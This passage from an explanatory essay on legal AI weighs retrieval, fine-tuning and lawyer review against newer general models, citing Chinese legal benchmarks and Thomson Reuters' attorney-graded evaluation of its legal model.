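Hu and colleagues found less benefit from retrieval. They gave models the three statutes that a search component ranked most relevant, and measured how closely the responses matched the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieval raised the untrained GLM4 model's score from 0.285 to 0.295, while their full training method raised it to 0.407. But GPT-4-turbo had drafted both the training answers and most of the reference answers, so training would bring a model's wording closer to the reference answers. The team didn't test retrieval with the trained model or report how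 it affected citation accuracy, where it should help most.

Retrieval can also supply the wrong law. In an example from Huang and colleagues, somebody asked whether they had to support a stepdaughter, and the search component returned an article on adopting stepchildren along with the relevant ones. A model then answered that the duty depended on whether the girl's biological parents had agreed to an adoption, although the person hadn't asked about adoption.

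Training can make a model less likely to use irrelevant law. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only relevant articles in the prompts, 26.1% of its responses included irrelevant law. Mixing irrelevant articles into the training prompts cut that share by almost half. Lawyers could help by marking which retrieved provisions apply to each question, since a model will still need to identify the right ones after the law changes.

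A library of reviewed answers would have a similar weakness. In the deposit example, the closest stored answer might concern a tenant who moved out on the day the lease ended, and a model could copy the deadline from that answer for a tenant who left three weeks early. The prompt should therefore include the statute, and lawyers should test the system on questions that differ from a stored answer by one decisive fact.

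### Specialised models and current general models

Even if review improves a specialised model, a developer may do better with a newer general model. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, the leading general models beat most legal ones. The best legal model, LegalOne-8B, scored 65.14% and outperformed several general models despite its small size. *LexRubric* suggests that the other legal models did worse mainly because most were older. A developer that spends a year reviewing data for an ageing base model could also fall behind newer general models.

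LegalOne-8B is evidence that legal training can work, but not that lawyer review is the reason. According to *LegalOne* (2026), a general-purpose model wrote step-by-step reasoning based on legal textbooks, commentaries and academic papers. The developers also had legal texts paraphrased to help LegalOne-8B learn from them, and used software to remove paraphrases whose meaning differed too much from the original.

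Specialised models may do better on narrow subjects. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports that a model built for labour law averaged 0.68 across 12 tasks, against 0.61 for the best general model and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. The general models it lists include GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026, so a newer general model might do as well as the labour law model or better.

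Chen and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters' large model averaged 78.4% on ten groups of legal tests, compared with 73.3% for the open model they started from and 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Their training therefore added about five points and brought the model level with a leading general one. The project cost about $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse.

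They also used blind scoring, as the ideal experiment would. Thirty-five attorney-editors wrote 2,009 legal queries based on their daily work and compared Thomson's responses with those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The editors preferred Thomson's response in 54–64% of comparisons, depending on the competitor, and the competitor's in 26–33%.

That preference had little to do with legal soundness. On a scale from 0 to 100, Thomson's average score for soundness ranged from 1.2 points below a competitor's to 2.4 points above. It led by more on completeness (5 to 10 points) and usefulness (6 to 9 points).

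Like DeliLaw's evaluation, this one compared whole systems. Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its competitors searched the web. When the team removed Thomson's legal tools and left only the news search, the attorney-editors preferred the full system on 57% of legal queries and the reduced one on 24%. That gap is about as large as Thomson's lead over its competitors, so access to the databases may explain much of it. To measure what the experts contributed, the team would have to retrain the model without the experts' data and give both versions the same tools.
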